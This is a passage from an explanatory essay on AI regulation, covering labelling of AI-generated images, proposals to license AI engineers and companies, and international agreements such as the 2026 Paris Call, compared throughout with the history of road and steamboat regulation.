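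A driver can read a stop sign directly, but a person can tell that an image is marked only if an app detects the mark and displays a label. A forger gains a lot by removing the mark or using a model that doesn't add one, so in this respect the mark is more like a number plate than a stop sign, which hardly anyone gains by removing. The AI Act requires the company that provides the system to add the mark. Businesses that publish deepfakes must disclose them, but the rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a private person who strips the mark from a picture does not break those rules.

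Labelling could make some fakes more convincing. If most AI-generated images carry a label, people may assume that an unlabelled image is real.

### Licences for engineers, developers and models

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to build AI. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes one for engineers who build commercial AI products. They would have to train, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical rules set by their profession. They could lose their livelihood if their work fell below a minimum standard.

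Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for hospitals in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools and judged none of them ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some. This is good evidence for an examination because it shows known mistakes that an examiner could ask about.

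Sharma also complains that companies tell engineers to cut corners. An examination can't prevent that, but the threat of losing a licence might. The American steamboat law of 1852 relied on the same threat.

However, a steamboat engineer controlled the boiler directly, while hundreds of people may work on a large AI model. It would often be hard to say whose decision caused a failure, and a licensed engineer might end up taking the blame for the company. Letting the profession police itself would also give its members a reason to keep newcomers out.

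The AI Act has a weak rule on competence, which does not require anyone to pass an examination. The rule originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Under the 2026 amendments, companies only have to take measures that support their staff's learning.

Other proposals would license companies. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for developers of advanced models. Smith told a Senate subcommittee that the framework was "a strong and positive step", according to Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). Congress did not enact the framework.

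Approving each AI model deals with the product itself, but officials would have to repeat the process for every major version. Licensing the company allows frequent updates, and the regulator can withdraw the licence, as California did with Cruise's permits. Britain combines the two methods for automated vehicles by approving the vehicle and holding a named company responsible for it. Neither method works well once a developer has published a model's weights.

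### International agreements

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Call has no legal force and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

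Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The request does not commit any country to act. Smith would rather start with one government. He thinks Britain is best placed to lead because its AI Security Institute has the strongest technical ability to test models and the US government views Britain more favourably than the EU.

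The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, so it does not create common safety rules for AI developers.

Road treaties were easier to agree on than limits on risky AI models would be. Under the Paris convention of 1909, each government that recognised foreign drivers' certificates gained the same recognition for its own motorists. Sharing alerts about AI incidents is a similar exchange, which may be why the signatories of the Paris Call could agree on it. Limits on risky models would benefit everyone but mostly burden the countries with the leading developers. The United States and China therefore have the most reason to stay out of an agreement on such limits, and without them it would not cover most of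 the leading models.

A year is also very little time. The Vienna convention on road signs came into force ten years after governments agreed on the text.
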